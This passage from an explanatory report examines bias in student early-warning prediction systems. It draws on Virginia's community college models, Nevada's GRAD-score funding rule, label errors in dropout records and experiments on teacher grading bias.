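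Government policy can quickly change the student body. According to *Fairness Theatre*, international enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew six-fold between 2009 and 2019, and growth continued until the federal government capped visas in 2024. At the college in that study, international students had consistently received the highest predicted success rates. If the cap changes which international students come, predictions for new arrivals will be based on data from students unlike them, and the system could easily fail to flag those who are struggling.

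Adding the year of entry as a predictor does not solve this. If a college marked leniently in 2020, a model given the year would learn that 2020 entrants tend to pass, which does not help it predict results for students who enter in 2026. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) warns that a model using cohort information this way can look accurate on old data by identifying which policy applied to each student.

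### The argument that minority records are too few

The usual argument that small numbers make a model less accurate for a group starts from how software fits the model. The software chooses the weights that minimize total error, and a large group contributes more to that total than a small one. If a predictor works differently in the small group, the weights will therefore suit the large group better.

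Suppose a college uses a placement test to predict final marks. For 90% of students, each extra point on the test goes with 2.0 extra marks, and for the other 10% it goes with 1.0. Both groups have the same average test score, the same spread of scores and the same average mark. A least-squares line fitted to everyone then has a slope equal to the average of the two true slopes, weighted by group size:

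0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.9.

For students who score 10 points above the average, the line predicts a final result 19 marks above the average. Those in the large group actually finish 20 marks above it and those in the small group 10, so the prediction is 1 mark too low for the large group and 9 marks too high for the small one.

Balancing the groups, by dropping records from the large one or giving more weight to the small one, changes the slope to 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. The prediction for these students is now 15 marks above average, which is off by 5 in both groups. The errors are equal, but the average squared error has risen from 9 to 25. A model with a separate slope for each group could be right about both without balancing them.

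In *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, Baker and Hawn describe software for detecting students' emotions that developers trained on urban, suburban and rural students together. It worked less well for each group than software trained only on that group.

Balancing is even less useful when groups differ in level instead of slope. Suppose each test point is worth 2.0 marks to everyone, but students in the small group finish 6 marks lower on average than others with the same test score, for reasons the college has not recorded. Balancing moves the fitted line towards the small group, but students with the same test score still get the same prediction whichever group they are in, so the calibration gap between the groups stays at 6 marks.

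Evidence from outside education also suggests that people overestimate how much unfairness comes from having too few records of a group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records from seven data sets, on subjects such as income, credit and skin disease, before training models on them. They then tested the models on unaltered data. They concluded that under-representation contributes less to discrimination than people usually claim, and that biased labels can contribute far more. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) found that raising a group's share of the training data improved, or at least did not hurt, the model's performance for that group, but that other factors must also affect fairness.

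*Representation Matters* (2021) gives a theoretical analysis in which an extra record helps most when it comes from a group with a small share of the training data, which supports collecting more records from such groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that estimation error can harm groups unequally even when they have equal numbers of records. When groups share a model, an error in a predictor's weight causes larger prediction errors in a group whose values on that predictor vary more.

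Evidence from the four universities, though less direct, suggests that scarce data was not the main cause of poor predictions. If it had been, the models should have done worst for the smallest groups. Instead, in 17 of the 24 comparisons that Gardner and colleagues made, the AUC was lowest for women who were not from under-represented minorities. These women were probably the largest or second-largest of the four groups at each university, judging by its enrolment figures.

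### Virginia's two models

Bird and colleagues built two models using records from a central system shared by Virginia's community colleges. The course model predicts whether a student will get an A, B or C in a given course, rather than a D, an F or a withdrawal. The degree model predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model's basic version used race as a predictor.

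| | Course model | Degree model |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 4,414,694 course enrolments | 323,182 students |
| Validation records | 754,209 course enrolments | 62,618 students |
| Predictors | 287 | 294 |
| Base rate, White / Black | 20% / 31% | 61% / 78% |
| Miss rate, White / Black | 48% / 40% | 16% / 9% |
| False discovery rate, White / Black | 51% / 44% | 13% / 10% |
| False-alarm rate, White / Black | 14% / 21% | 20% / 36% |
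| AUC, White / Black | 0.801 / 0.777 | 0.893 / 0.880 |

The researchers count success as the "positive" result, so their figures are converted in the table. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the other rates using the formula for DEWS and COMPAS.

As in Wisconsin, the models gave more false alarms for Black students who succeeded and underestimated the risk of Black students near the cut-off. In the course model, Black students passed less often than White students at almost every score level. If the colleges had offered help to the lowest-scoring 30% of students, 53.8% of the White students selected would have passed, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. Some Black students just above the cut-off were therefore at higher risk than some White students who would have got help. The same error would favour Black students if a college used the highest scores to fill an honours programme.

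To express this gap as a number of students, the researchers ran a simulation. They selected everyone in the bottom tenth of scores, then replaced the highest-scoring White student in that group with the lowest-scoring Black student outside it. They repeated the swap until the selected Black and White students passed at the same rate. The number of Black students flagged rose by 23.3%, from 14.1% to 17.3% of all Black students, and the number of White students flagged fell by 14%.

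Like the false discovery rate, the simulation averages over all the flagged students, so it probably overstates the fault. Suppose every score is correct, and each flagged student has either a 30% or a 60% chance of passing. If a quarter of the flagged White students and 60% of the flagged Black students have the lower chance, 52.5% of the flagged White students and 42% of the flagged Black students will pass. The procedure would then start swapping students even though there was nothing to correct.

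In the course model, comparing students with similar scores shows a real gap as well. The evidence for the degree model is weaker. Among its lowest-scoring 30%, 4.1% of White students and 3.4% of Black students finished, and a difference that small could easily come from Black students having lower scores within the flagged group.

The size of the gap at particular cut-offs also changed between versions of the study. In the 2023 working paper, the simulated increase for the course model was between 23% and 25% at every cut-off. In the published version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), the course model's bias was larger for the bottom half of scores than for the bottom tenth. In both versions, the bias would direct help away from Black students near the cut-off and was worse for new students.

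### Testing the explanations

To test whether the gap arose because there were fewer records of Black students, Bird and colleagues discarded records of non-Black students until the two groups were the same size, then refitted the models. The gap in the course model hardly changed. In the degree model, the gap grew when the cut-off was the bottom tenth and stayed about the same at higher cut-offs. Duplicating Black students' records and reweighting them gave very similar results.

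The standard errors in the working paper imply that the course model's validation data alone included more than 100,000 course enrolments by Black students. With that many records, collecting more of the same kind would add little.

The researchers also considered whether Black and White students were choosing different courses, so that "success" meant different things. Black students were more likely to take courses with high pass rates and to enter degree programmes with low completion rates. But fitting separate models for the five most popular courses left the gap about the same or slightly larger. Separate models for the five most popular degree programmes and the five largest colleges did not consistently reduce it either, although one science programme had almost no gap.

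Adding race as a predictor had opposite effects in the two models. In the course model, it substantially reduced the gap, especially in the bottom tenth, without reducing accuracy. The weight on being Black was −0.3 in log-odds, which would lower a 50% chance of passing to about 43%. This resembles the example where groups differ in level, because the college's other records had missed something that was correlated with race and affected whether students passed, and balancing the groups could not add that information.

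In the degree model, the weight on being Black was only −0.03 and not statistically significant. Adding race to the model made the gap slightly larger, and fitting a separate model for each race made it much larger at most cut-offs. The researchers attribute this partly to how they set the cut-off. A separate model places exactly a tenth of Black students in its bottom tenth, while the shared model placed considerably more of them there.

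The pooled-slope problem had little effect on the course model's AUC, which rose by only about 0.001 for either group when each was given its own weights. Some weights did differ by race in the separate models. For example, a student's age was the second most important predictor of passing a course for White students but only the tenth for Black students.

The most informative test compared new students with returning ones. A first-term student has no college marks, credits or record of withdrawals, so the course model can use only age, the student's current programme and course load, and facts about the course and instructor. The researchers put zeros in the empty columns and marked the student as new. In both models, the gap among first-term students was more than double the gap among returning students. Fitting separate models to new and returning students reduced the gap, mostly by modest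 amounts.

If the colleges had no information about any student, the course model would have to give everyone the same score, the average pass rate of about 75%. But about 80% of White students and 69% of Black students passed, so there would be a calibration gap of about 10 points. Rebalancing would change that shared score but not the gap. Better records narrow the gap if they capture why students with the same score have different outcomes.

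This mechanism can operate even when Black and White students have equally thin records, but in Virginia, Black students' records were thinner. They were 17% more likely than White students to be in their first term in the course data and 25% more likely in the degree data, so a larger share of them had records for which the scores were least reliable.

The second English course, one of the popular courses, gives some further support. Students usually have to pass the first course before taking it, so almost all of them have a college record. The gap there was much smaller than in the other four courses. But this is only one course, and students who have passed a prerequisite may differ in other ways too.

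Returning students had a gap as well, so short histories don't fully explain it. Bird and colleagues suspect that college records are simply less informative about Black students. The AUC was lower for Black students in both models, and most other measures of fit showed the same pattern, but one was slightly higher for Black students in the course model. The researchers suggest adding high-school transcripts, surveys of new students or activity on learning platforms. For Ruth, the first step would be to request her marks from her old school.

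### Groups of a few dozen

Having too few records can still harm groups much smaller than Virginia's Black students. In the placement-test example, the remedy was a separate slope for the small group, which the college would have to estimate from that group's records alone. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and marks have a standard deviation of 20 around the line. The estimated slope would have a standard error of about 4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of students in the group. With 400 students the standard error is 0.2, well below the error of 0.9 from using the pooled slope of 1.9. With 16 students it is 1.0, slightly worse than using the pooled slope. A model with hundreds of predictors needs many more students than this single-predictor example.

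Baker and Hawn describe a college graduation model that predicted poorly for Indigenous students, who were a very small share of the sample. Some colleges are too small to have much data on anyone. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used records of 720 students at a private university in Wisconsin, 192 of whom left. Researchers at three universities each built a model from these records, and the models missed between 58% and 63% of the leavers. If the test set was a fifth of the records, as the study describes, it contained about 38 leavers, so the best and worst models differed by only about two missed leavers.

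Small numbers also make unfairness hard to measure. If ten students in a group fail and the system's true miss rate is 40%, the measured rate could easily land anywhere from 20% to 70% by chance, and would fall outside that range about one time in seventeen. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated models that treated two groups identically and found that small groups could make the measured bias much too large or much too small. A college that corrected for bias that didn't exist could make its system unfair.

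Researchers sometimes respond by leaving such groups out of the results. *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (2022) trained its models on every student but did not report error rates for categories with fewer than ten students. This avoids publishing meaningless numbers, but readers can't tell how the system treats those students. Choi and colleagues recommend using larger groups where possible and otherwise publishing a range of plausible values with each estimate. They also warn that collecting more data on marginalised students can mean watching them more closely.

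## Outcomes that stand in for needing help

Fuller records would have helped Virginia's models predict who passes a course or finishes a degree, but they would not have shown the colleges whether a student who is likely to fail needs help or would benefit from it. Colleges can therefore help the wrong students even when a model predicts these outcomes perfectly.

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, which often measure traits that nobody can observe directly, so the evidence for their validity has to be indirect. A college could test whether "will not graduate on time" is a valid measure of needing help by comparing it with counsellors' judgements and students' own accounts. It could also look for students who finish late for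 reasons unrelated to need, such as a year abroad. High accuracy would not show that the label is valid, because accuracy measures only how well the model predicts the label.

### Three students and one grant

A college adviser has $500 to give to one of three students. Daniel is caring for a dying parent in another city and has missed most of the term, and nothing the college offers would change his chances of passing. Leila's car has broken down, and she cannot get to campus without it. Owen works nights, sleeps four hours a day and understands little of what he hands in, but he will pass narrowly and finish on time.

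| | Chance of not graduating on time without the grant | Chance with the grant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Leila | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Owen | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

An early-warning system would rank Daniel first. If the college wants as many graduates as possible, it should give the money to Leila. If it wants to relieve hardship, Daniel or Owen may have a better claim, but we can't tell which from the table because its probabilities don't measure hardship.

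Without help, a student has some risk *r* of not graduating. With help, the risk is *s*, so help raises the student's chance of graduating by *r* − *s*. An early-warning system estimates something close to *r*, because it learns from what happened to past students under ordinary conditions. Ranking students by *r* gives the same order as ranking them by *r* − *s* only if the benefit rises with the risk. This has to be partly true, because a student with a 3% risk cannot gain more than 3 percentage points, but a student with a high risk may not benefit at all.

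The difference can be large. If a programme with 100 places lowers the risk by 2 percentage points for students like Daniel and by 15 for students like Leila, it would produce 2 extra graduates if filled with students like Daniel and 15 if filled with students like Leila. A more accurate model would not help, because it would only rank students like Daniel first more reliably.

The label becomes unfair when it tracks need more closely in one group than in another. Suppose 300 students in group A and 300 in group B are struggling badly, and everyone else graduates on time. In A, 80% of the struggling students graduate on time anyway, perhaps because their parents can pay for tutors. In B, only half do. A system that predicted graduation perfectly would have false-alarm and miss rates of zero in both groups, measured against graduation. But it would flag only 60 of the struggling students in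 A and 150 in B, passing over 240 in A and 150 in B.

### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known example of this fault comes from American health care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that hospitals used to choose patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

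The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But when the researchers compared it with the patients' medical records, they found that Black patients at the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients at that score. This gap arose because Black patients generated roughly $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of illnesses, in part due to poorer access to care. The researchers estimated that if the software had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients would have made up 47% of those automatically referred, rather than 18%.

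They also trained new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Like a hospital's bills, a school's graduation list reflects what the institution did as well as the state of the person. An audit that uses the same record as the model cannot detect errors that come from mixing the two.

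The comparison with medicine is weak in other ways. Obermeyer and colleagues also had records of illnesses and test results, which reflected need much more closely than cost did. Schools rarely have anything similar. Graduation is also worth having for its own sake, whereas patients don't join a health programme to lower the cost of their care. The bias may also run in the opposite direction, so a proxy in education need not harm the same group as the proxy in medicine did. Lower spending hid the illnesses of Black patients, but Black students in Wisconsin and Virginia had worse recorded outcomes than White students, so a label based on those outcomes tends to give them higher priority for help.

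### The argument for predicting graduation anyway

The case for using on-time graduation has five steps, each open to an objection.

1. Schools must rely on some existing record, because none of them records need. They could start recording it, though, by asking students how they are coping or asking teachers who is struggling. Those answers would have faults too, since students hide trouble and teachers have favourites.
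2. Students who will not graduate on time need help, and most of the others do not. Owen is a counterexample. So is a teenager who has just arrived in the country and plans to take five years over high school while learning English.
3. The model estimates the risk well enough in every group to put students in order. A school can check this, but the scores in Wisconsin and Virginia failed it.
4. Students at higher risk gain more from help. Daniel gains nothing, and few schools have measured who does gain.
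5. No other available measure comes closer to need. The main rival is family poverty, which is easier to explain to a parent but misses a well-off student who is failing.

The argument is most convincing for help aimed at graduation itself, such as a class for making up a failed course. It is less convincing for general support, which schools also give to students who will graduate. Nevada relies on all five steps of the argument to distribute nearly $200 million a year.

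### Nevada's graduation score

Nevada pays its school districts extra for pupils it counts as at risk. *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, a 2024 slide presentation by the state's education department, quotes the legal definition of these pupils as the fifth "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate". The State Board of Education chooses the measure, and may consider poverty, the risk of dropping out, or low academic proficiency. Nevada uses a pupil's chance of not graduating to stand in for the need that the law describes.

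That measure is the GRAD score, short for Graduation Related Analytic Data. It comes from Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software Nevada's schools use to keep records. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that the model behind the score has 75 inputs, including test scores, household size, behaviour incidents and how often students and parents log in. The model converts each student's estimated chance of graduating into a number from 50 to 150. The company publishes the list of inputs but not their weights.

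The Commission on School Funding's *Summary Minutes of the Comission Meeting* (2024) describe in unusual detail how the score works. Three people from the company, including its founder, answered questions from the commission, which advises the state on its funding formula. They explained that the model uses records from only the current and previous school years, counts bad behaviour but not good, and compares students with others in their school, district, postal area and state. A ten-point gap means a larger difference in the chance of graduating at the bottom of the scale than at the top, which helps counsellors tell apart the students they worry about most.

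Every October the state finds the cutoff score for the lowest fifth of students and counts those at or below it. In the first year the cutoff was 72. Each counted student adds 35% of the state's base amount to the district's next budget. In the 2025 fiscal year, that added $3,294 per student.

Before this, Nevada counted students as at risk if they were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. Lieberman reports that the number of students who qualified for at-risk funding fell from 288,000 in 2022–23 to 63,000 in 2023–24, but total funding did not fall with it. Districts shared $198.7 million in 2023–24, or $3,137 per counted student. The same amount spread over 288,000 students would have been about $690 each. Megan Peterson, the state official in charge of school funding, told Lieberman that the old count left only $200 to $300 per pupil, too little to pay for any service.

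At Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools with almost 4,000 students, the number classified as at-risk fell from about 1,700 to 45, and the group's head was considering cuts to after-school tutoring. Another charter school, with nearly 800 students, had three classified as at-risk. The state pays based on the previous year's count, and all three had left by the time the money arrived.

### Why 225,000 students dropped out of the count

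The model's choice of students accounts for only a small part of the fall in money for low-income students, though critics usually blame the model. *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank New America, makes this criticism.

Most of the drop came from limiting the list to one fifth of students. Nevada had about 485,000 students, so the limit alone capped the number at 97,000. The cap would have been the same if the state had chosen students from the poorest families instead.

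Nevada also counts each student in only one funding category. An at-risk student who has a disability or is learning English brings in special-education or English-learner money instead of at-risk money. The lowest fifth had 97,000 students and districts received at-risk money for 63,000, so this rule removed about 34,000. Those students still brought in extra funding, and the English-learner payment is larger than the at-risk payment, but being at risk did not increase the amount.

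The one-category rule could explain some of the fall only if the 288,000 included those students, and Lieberman does not say whether it did. Figures in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation WestEd for the state, suggest that it did not. In the report, 82% of Nevada's students, or about 398,000, were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch in 2023–24. Under a different poverty measure, the rule would remove about 30% of low-income students. Taking 30% off 398,000 leaves about 280,000, close to the old count.

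The students the model selected were more likely than other low-income students to have a disability or be learning English, so the one-category rule removed 35% of them instead of 30%, a difference of about 5,000 students.

| Source of the fall | If the 288,000 included students from the other categories | If it already left them out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to the lowest fifth | 191,000 | 220,000 |
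| One category per student | 29,000 | 0 |
| The model's choice of students | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 225,000 | 225,000 |

These estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would make the model the main cause. The model determined which students were counted, within a total set by law.

The software did influence the law, however. Infinite Campus sorts students by percentile and, by default, labels the lowest 5% high risk and the next 15% medium risk. State officials told the commission that they had kept this default, partly because a larger group would get less money per student and partly because about a fifth of Nevada's students did not graduate on time.

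Punam Mathur, a member of the commission, argued that the state had never picked 20%; it had asked for every student at medium or high risk, and 20% was the result. But those two groups are fixed at 5% and 15% of students, so they add up to 20% however students are doing. Mark Mathers, the finance chief of the Washoe County schools, called the match with the graduation rate a "fallacious correlation", because the money is supposed to make fewer students fail. He also pointed out that in a depression far more than a fifth of students would be at risk. Using a fixed share identifies the worst-off students but doesn't measure how many need help. The company's staff replied that Nevada could set a fixed level of risk instead and let the number of students rise and fall.

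### What WestEd tested and what it assumed

Tanner and colleagues argue that the score targets need better than lunch eligibility does. They are clearly right that lunch eligibility is too broad to direct money to the neediest students. They found that 96% of at-risk students were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, but so were 79% of all other students. The score can also combine facts, so that a student who is in foster care and failing ranks below one who is in foster care and doing well.

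There is further evidence that the GRAD score finds students in difficulty. In 2023–24, 60% of at-risk students scored at the lowest of four levels in English, compared with 26% of other students. In mathematics, 70% of at-risk students and 32% of others did. More than half of the students in foster care counted as at risk. Construct validity requires this kind of indirect evidence, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The model calculates the score partly from school performance, so we would expect students with low GRAD scores to do badly on tests.

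In the same data, 61% of students at the lowest level in English did not count as at risk under Nevada's definition. Much of this follows from the limit, since 34% of students were at that level and only 20% could be classified as at risk. Still, low proficiency is one of the signs of need that the law lists.

The at-risk shares differ widely by race:

| Group | Share counted as at risk, 2023–24 |
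|---|---|
| Black | 46% |
| Hispanic | 23% |
| White | 9% |
| Asian | 4% |
| All students | 20% |

These shares cover everyone in the lowest fifth, including students for whom districts got money from another category. They also come from an early version of the model, which used race and gender as inputs. Infinite Campus told the commission in February 2024 that both were slightly predictive and that it would consider dropping them from the version due that July.

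The 46% share is not enough to tell whether the score is fair to Black students. If Black students in Nevada are much less likely to graduate on time, an accurate score would put more of them in the lowest fifth. Because the flag brings money, the concern under the support argument is that the score might flag too few of them. Virginia's course model underestimated Black students' risk relative to White students', and Nevada's score could do the same even though it flags 46% of the state's Black students.

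To find out, someone would have to compare the graduation rates of Black and White students with the same GRAD score. Tanner and colleagues did not compare the scores with graduation for any group, and their case for better targeting begins "Assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating". With two years of data, they could not have followed most students to graduation, but they could have checked those then in twelfth grade.

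The company's own evidence is a figure of about 95%, which Lieberman describes as the share of predictions that are accurate. The commission's minutes show that the figure is an AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. An AUC that high means the ranking is very good, not that 95% of predictions are right, and it could hide a large error for one group. Jason Goudie, the finance chief in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, asked for separate figures for elementary, middle and high schools, and the company said it had them and could provide them. The minutes record no request for figures by race.

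Age may matter as much as race. The company knows the outcomes of fewer students who entered its records in elementary school, so it has less data to learn from. Goudie said that elementary students tended to have very low scores, so districts that distributed the money by score alone would send most of it to elementary schools. He did not believe that all of Clark County's at-risk students were that young.

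### Whether the money goes where it helps

Tanner and colleagues also produced some incidental evidence on whether the students at highest risk gain most from help. Nevada rates its schools from one to five stars and gives extra support to those with one star. The researchers compared schools just below the one-star threshold with schools just above it, the method Perdomo and colleagues used on Wisconsin's risk labels. The table gives the effect of a one-star rating on test scores in Clark County, in standard deviations.

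| | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| All students | +0.33 | +0.29 |
| At-risk students | +0.20 | +0.08 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from no effect. At-risk students seem to have gained less than students in general, but the case for ranking by risk depends on their gaining more. The evidence is limited because the researchers did not test whether the gap could be due to chance, and because the support went to whole schools. They suggest that at-risk students may respond less to that kind of support, or may already have been getting individual help elsewhere. More tutoring for each student might suit them better. Nobody has published an estimate of how Nevada's at-risk funding affects the students it is meant for.

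In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (May 2026), the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now says that the state punishes success, because a school loses the money for extra help when that help lifts a student out of the lowest fifth. The group cites a principal who had worked hard to keep a homeless student on track, but the student did not qualify for the money.

Turnover is high. Of the 63,047 students in the first count, only 33,639, or 53%, were still in it a year later. Some had left Nevada's public schools or moved to another funding category, but 16,984 had risen above the cut-off. The group treats these students as having improved, and many probably had. But scores also move up and down by chance, so some of the students in any year's lowest fifth will be outside it the next year without having changed much. A student can also rise above the cut-off because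 others have fallen below it. A student who leaves the count does not necessarily lose help. Goudie said he knew of no principals who kept the money for the lowest fifth, and that schools spent it on programmes such as after-school tutoring that any student could join.

The complaint is still right that risk is a flawed measure of need. If a student is on track only because of weekly tutoring, her risk is low but she still needs the tutoring. A doctor who stopped a patient's blood-pressure tablets because her blood pressure was normal would make the same mistake. Someone who thinks the state should pay only for students currently in danger will think the turnover shows the score is working as intended. The law's wording, "most in need of additional services", seems closer to the group's view.

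Educate Nevada Now would prefer direct certification, which identifies students whose families already receive certain kinds of public assistance. It doesn't depend on students' marks, so a school wouldn't lose money when its teaching raises them. Eligibility would also change less from year to year. Tanner and colleagues estimate that between 12% and 14% of students would have lost eligibility in a year because their certification changed (the tables and appendix differ), compared with the 27% who rose above the GRAD cut-off. In Washoe County, the at-risk count fell by 36% in a year under the GRAD score and would have fallen by 7% under direct certification.

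The drawback is cost, because direct certification would have covered about 143,000 students in 2023–24. The group estimates 90,000 to 100,000 but does not explain the difference. If the state spent the same total on 143,000 students, funding would fall from about $3,300 to about $1,400 per student. Under direct certification, the state would also pay nothing for the 26% of at-risk students whose families are not on assistance, unless they qualified in another category.

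David Knight, a professor of education finance, suggested to Lieberman that payments should shrink gradually as scores rise. New America also favours a sliding scale. Under the present rule, a student just below the cut-off brings in over $3,000 and a student just above it brings in nothing, although their risks are nearly identical. A sliding scale would reduce the financial effect of turnover and errors, because a small change in a score would mean a small change in money. Payments would still be based on students' risk rather than on how much they would benefit from help.

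### Where Nevada's rules stand

The commission voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit and let the State Board decide every two years how many students to count. But the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) shows that the limit was still in the law in May 2026. Removing it was one of four possible topics for the single bill that the commission may ask the legislature to draft.

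Another of the four was the one-category rule, which lets a student carry only one funding weight. Educate Nevada Now says that Nevada is the only state that does not allow more than one. According to the minutes of the Commission on School Funding (2025), however, only 25 states allow it. In February 2026 the commission supported letting students count as both at risk and English learners, perhaps at a discount, but only if the state provides more money. Students in special education would still count once.

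The model has changed, but the public record is unclear about how much. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that race and gender are no longer inputs. Yet the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) says that in November 2025 members raised legal and ethical concerns about gender as a factor in the algorithm, after WestEd presented its finding that boys were more likely than girls to count as at risk. That finding came from the older model, which may explain the confusion.

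A 2025 law requires the commission to review how the state identifies at-risk students. At the November meeting, members asked for several more years of data on turnover, ways to smooth yearly swings in funding, and an index that gives similar results with fewer variables. A subcommittee of the State Board has been considering direct certification, homelessness, foster care and test performance as replacements. *Pupil-Centered Funding Plan Reporting and Return on Investment* (2026), a March presentation, lists an analysis of how at-risk status affects students' outcomes, which could begin to show whether the money helps.

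Educate Nevada Now says that Clark County lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the 2025–26 school year. Hernandez (2026) reported in November, in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*, that state and district officials were proposing changes to the wider funding formula to protect districts with falling enrolment. Removing the one-fifth limit would require a new law, and the legislature's next regular session begins in February 2027.

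## Outcomes recorded wrongly for some groups

The dispute in Nevada is about which outcome the state should predict, a question of construct validity that checking files can't settle. Even after a state chooses an outcome, some of its records of that outcome can be false, which is called label error. For example, a school might record a girl as a dropout when she moved away and graduated somewhere else, a mistake a clerk could discover by calling her. Label error makes a system unfair when schools make such mistakes more often about one group's students than about another's.

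### What false records do to a group's rate

Write *p* for the true share of a group that has the bad outcome, *m* for the share of those bad outcomes that the school records as good, and *f* for the share of good outcomes that it records as bad. (In the earlier formulas, *m* and *f* were the system's errors. Here they are errors in the records.) The recorded rate is then

*r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

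Suppose 20% of the students in each of two groups, A and B, drop out. The district records every outcome in A correctly. In B, 10% of the students who complete school do so after transferring, and the district records them as dropouts. A's recorded dropout rate is 20%, and B's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

Now suppose a model predicts the records perfectly, so that it flags 200 students in A and 280 in B.

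| Group B | Checked against the records | Checked against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 0% | 80 of 280 = 29% |

All three rates are zero for A on either check. An auditor who used the district's records would therefore find no errors and conclude that the system treats both groups alike. A system that flagged only the real dropouts would look worse, because the auditor would conclude that it missed 80 of B's 280 dropouts and none of A's.

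No real model predicts that well, but a weaker one can pick up the same error. If B's families move often and the records include changes of address, the model will learn that moving is associated with dropping out. It will then give higher risk scores to later students who move, including those who stay in the district and graduate.

Recording errors can also cancel out in the overall dropout rate. If the district missed 40% of B's dropouts and recorded 10% of its completers as dropouts, B's recorded rate would still match its true rate of 20%, although 160 of its 1,000 labels would be false. A district that compared its dropout rate with a reliable outside estimate would not detect these errors.

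Recording errors can distort a comparison between groups even when the error rates are the same for both. The formula can also be written as *r* = *f* + *p*(1 − *m* − *f*), so if two groups have the same *m* and *f*, the gap between their recorded rates is the true gap times (1 − *m* − *f*). If both error rates are 10%, true rates of 10% and 30% are recorded as 18% and 34%.

### Students who leave

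Dropout records are prone to both kinds of error, because a school has to classify students who are no longer there. Under American federal rules, a high school can remove a student who transfers from its graduation figures only if it has written confirmation of the move. Otherwise the student counts as a non-graduate. If Ruth's family moves again next year and her new school never asks for her file, her current district may have no proof of where she went. State records help with moves between districts, but a district can still lose track of a student who leaves the state. Families who leave the country, or leave in a hurry, are probably the hardest to trace, so this rule is likely to wrongly count more students as non-graduates among migrants than among families who don't move.

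Schools have an incentive to under-report dropouts when they are judged on their dropout rates. Houston officials judged schools partly on these rates, and in 2003 state auditors examined the records of 16 middle and high schools there. They concluded that the schools should have reported more than half of about 5,500 leavers as dropouts but had not. Sharpstown High School had reported no dropouts. If schools serving one group had a true dropout rate of 20% but reported only half of their dropouts, the recorded rate would be 10%, and a model trained on those records would greatly underestimate similar students' risk of dropping out.

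Recording dropouts as having left for other reasons, as happened in Houston, therefore moves students down the list for help, while wrongly recording transfers as dropouts moves students like Ruth up it.

The federal graduation rate counts a student who leaves school and earns an equivalency diploma, such as the GED, as a non-graduate, but the National Center for Education Statistics does not count the same student as a dropout in its main measure. If a district's label means "earned a regular diploma in four years", it is correct to record a bad outcome for this student. But counsellors who read the label as "dropped out" will be wrong about the student, and they will be wrong more often about groups whose members often take the equivalency exam.

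### Identical work under different names

Course models like Virginia's use marks as labels. A mark is wrong when it differs from what the work deserved, and the cleanest test for this is to have teachers mark the same work under different student names.

David Quinn's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021) describes an experiment in which 1,549 American teachers rated a second-grade boy's short story about his weekend. In one version the boy mentioned his brother Dashawn, to suggest that he was Black, and in the other the brother was called Connor. On a scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", about 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at grade level or higher, and the share was 4.7 percentage points lower for the Dashawn version. If the Connor ratings were right and grade level counts as a pass, teachers failed the Dashawn version in about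 13% of the cases where it should have passed.

The same teachers then used a rubric that asked only how well the boy had recounted an event, and about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings. This suggests that clear criteria reduce bias, but the rubric always came second and had four levels instead of seven, so the criteria may not be the only reason for the result. Quinn also cautions that teachers might treat their own students differently from an unfamiliar student on a screen.

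Other experiments have found different patterns of bias. Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status*, gave 1,717 Spanish trainee teachers an essay and a student file, and randomly varied the student's name, background and school record. The same essays scored 0.2 points higher out of 10 under Moroccan names than under Spanish names. Yet the trainees thought students with Moroccan names were less likely to reach the academic track years later. The researchers had expected lower essay marks too, and they suggest that the trainees were compensating for disadvantage.

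Essays also got 0.28 points more if the student's file showed no failed subjects that term, and 0.27 more if it described good behaviour and effort, although neither has anything to do with the quality of the essay. These effects are small next to the 2.8-point difference between the good and bad versions of the essay. But if teachers mark this way in class, an earlier failure predicts a later one partly because teachers know about it, which will make a model look more accurate.

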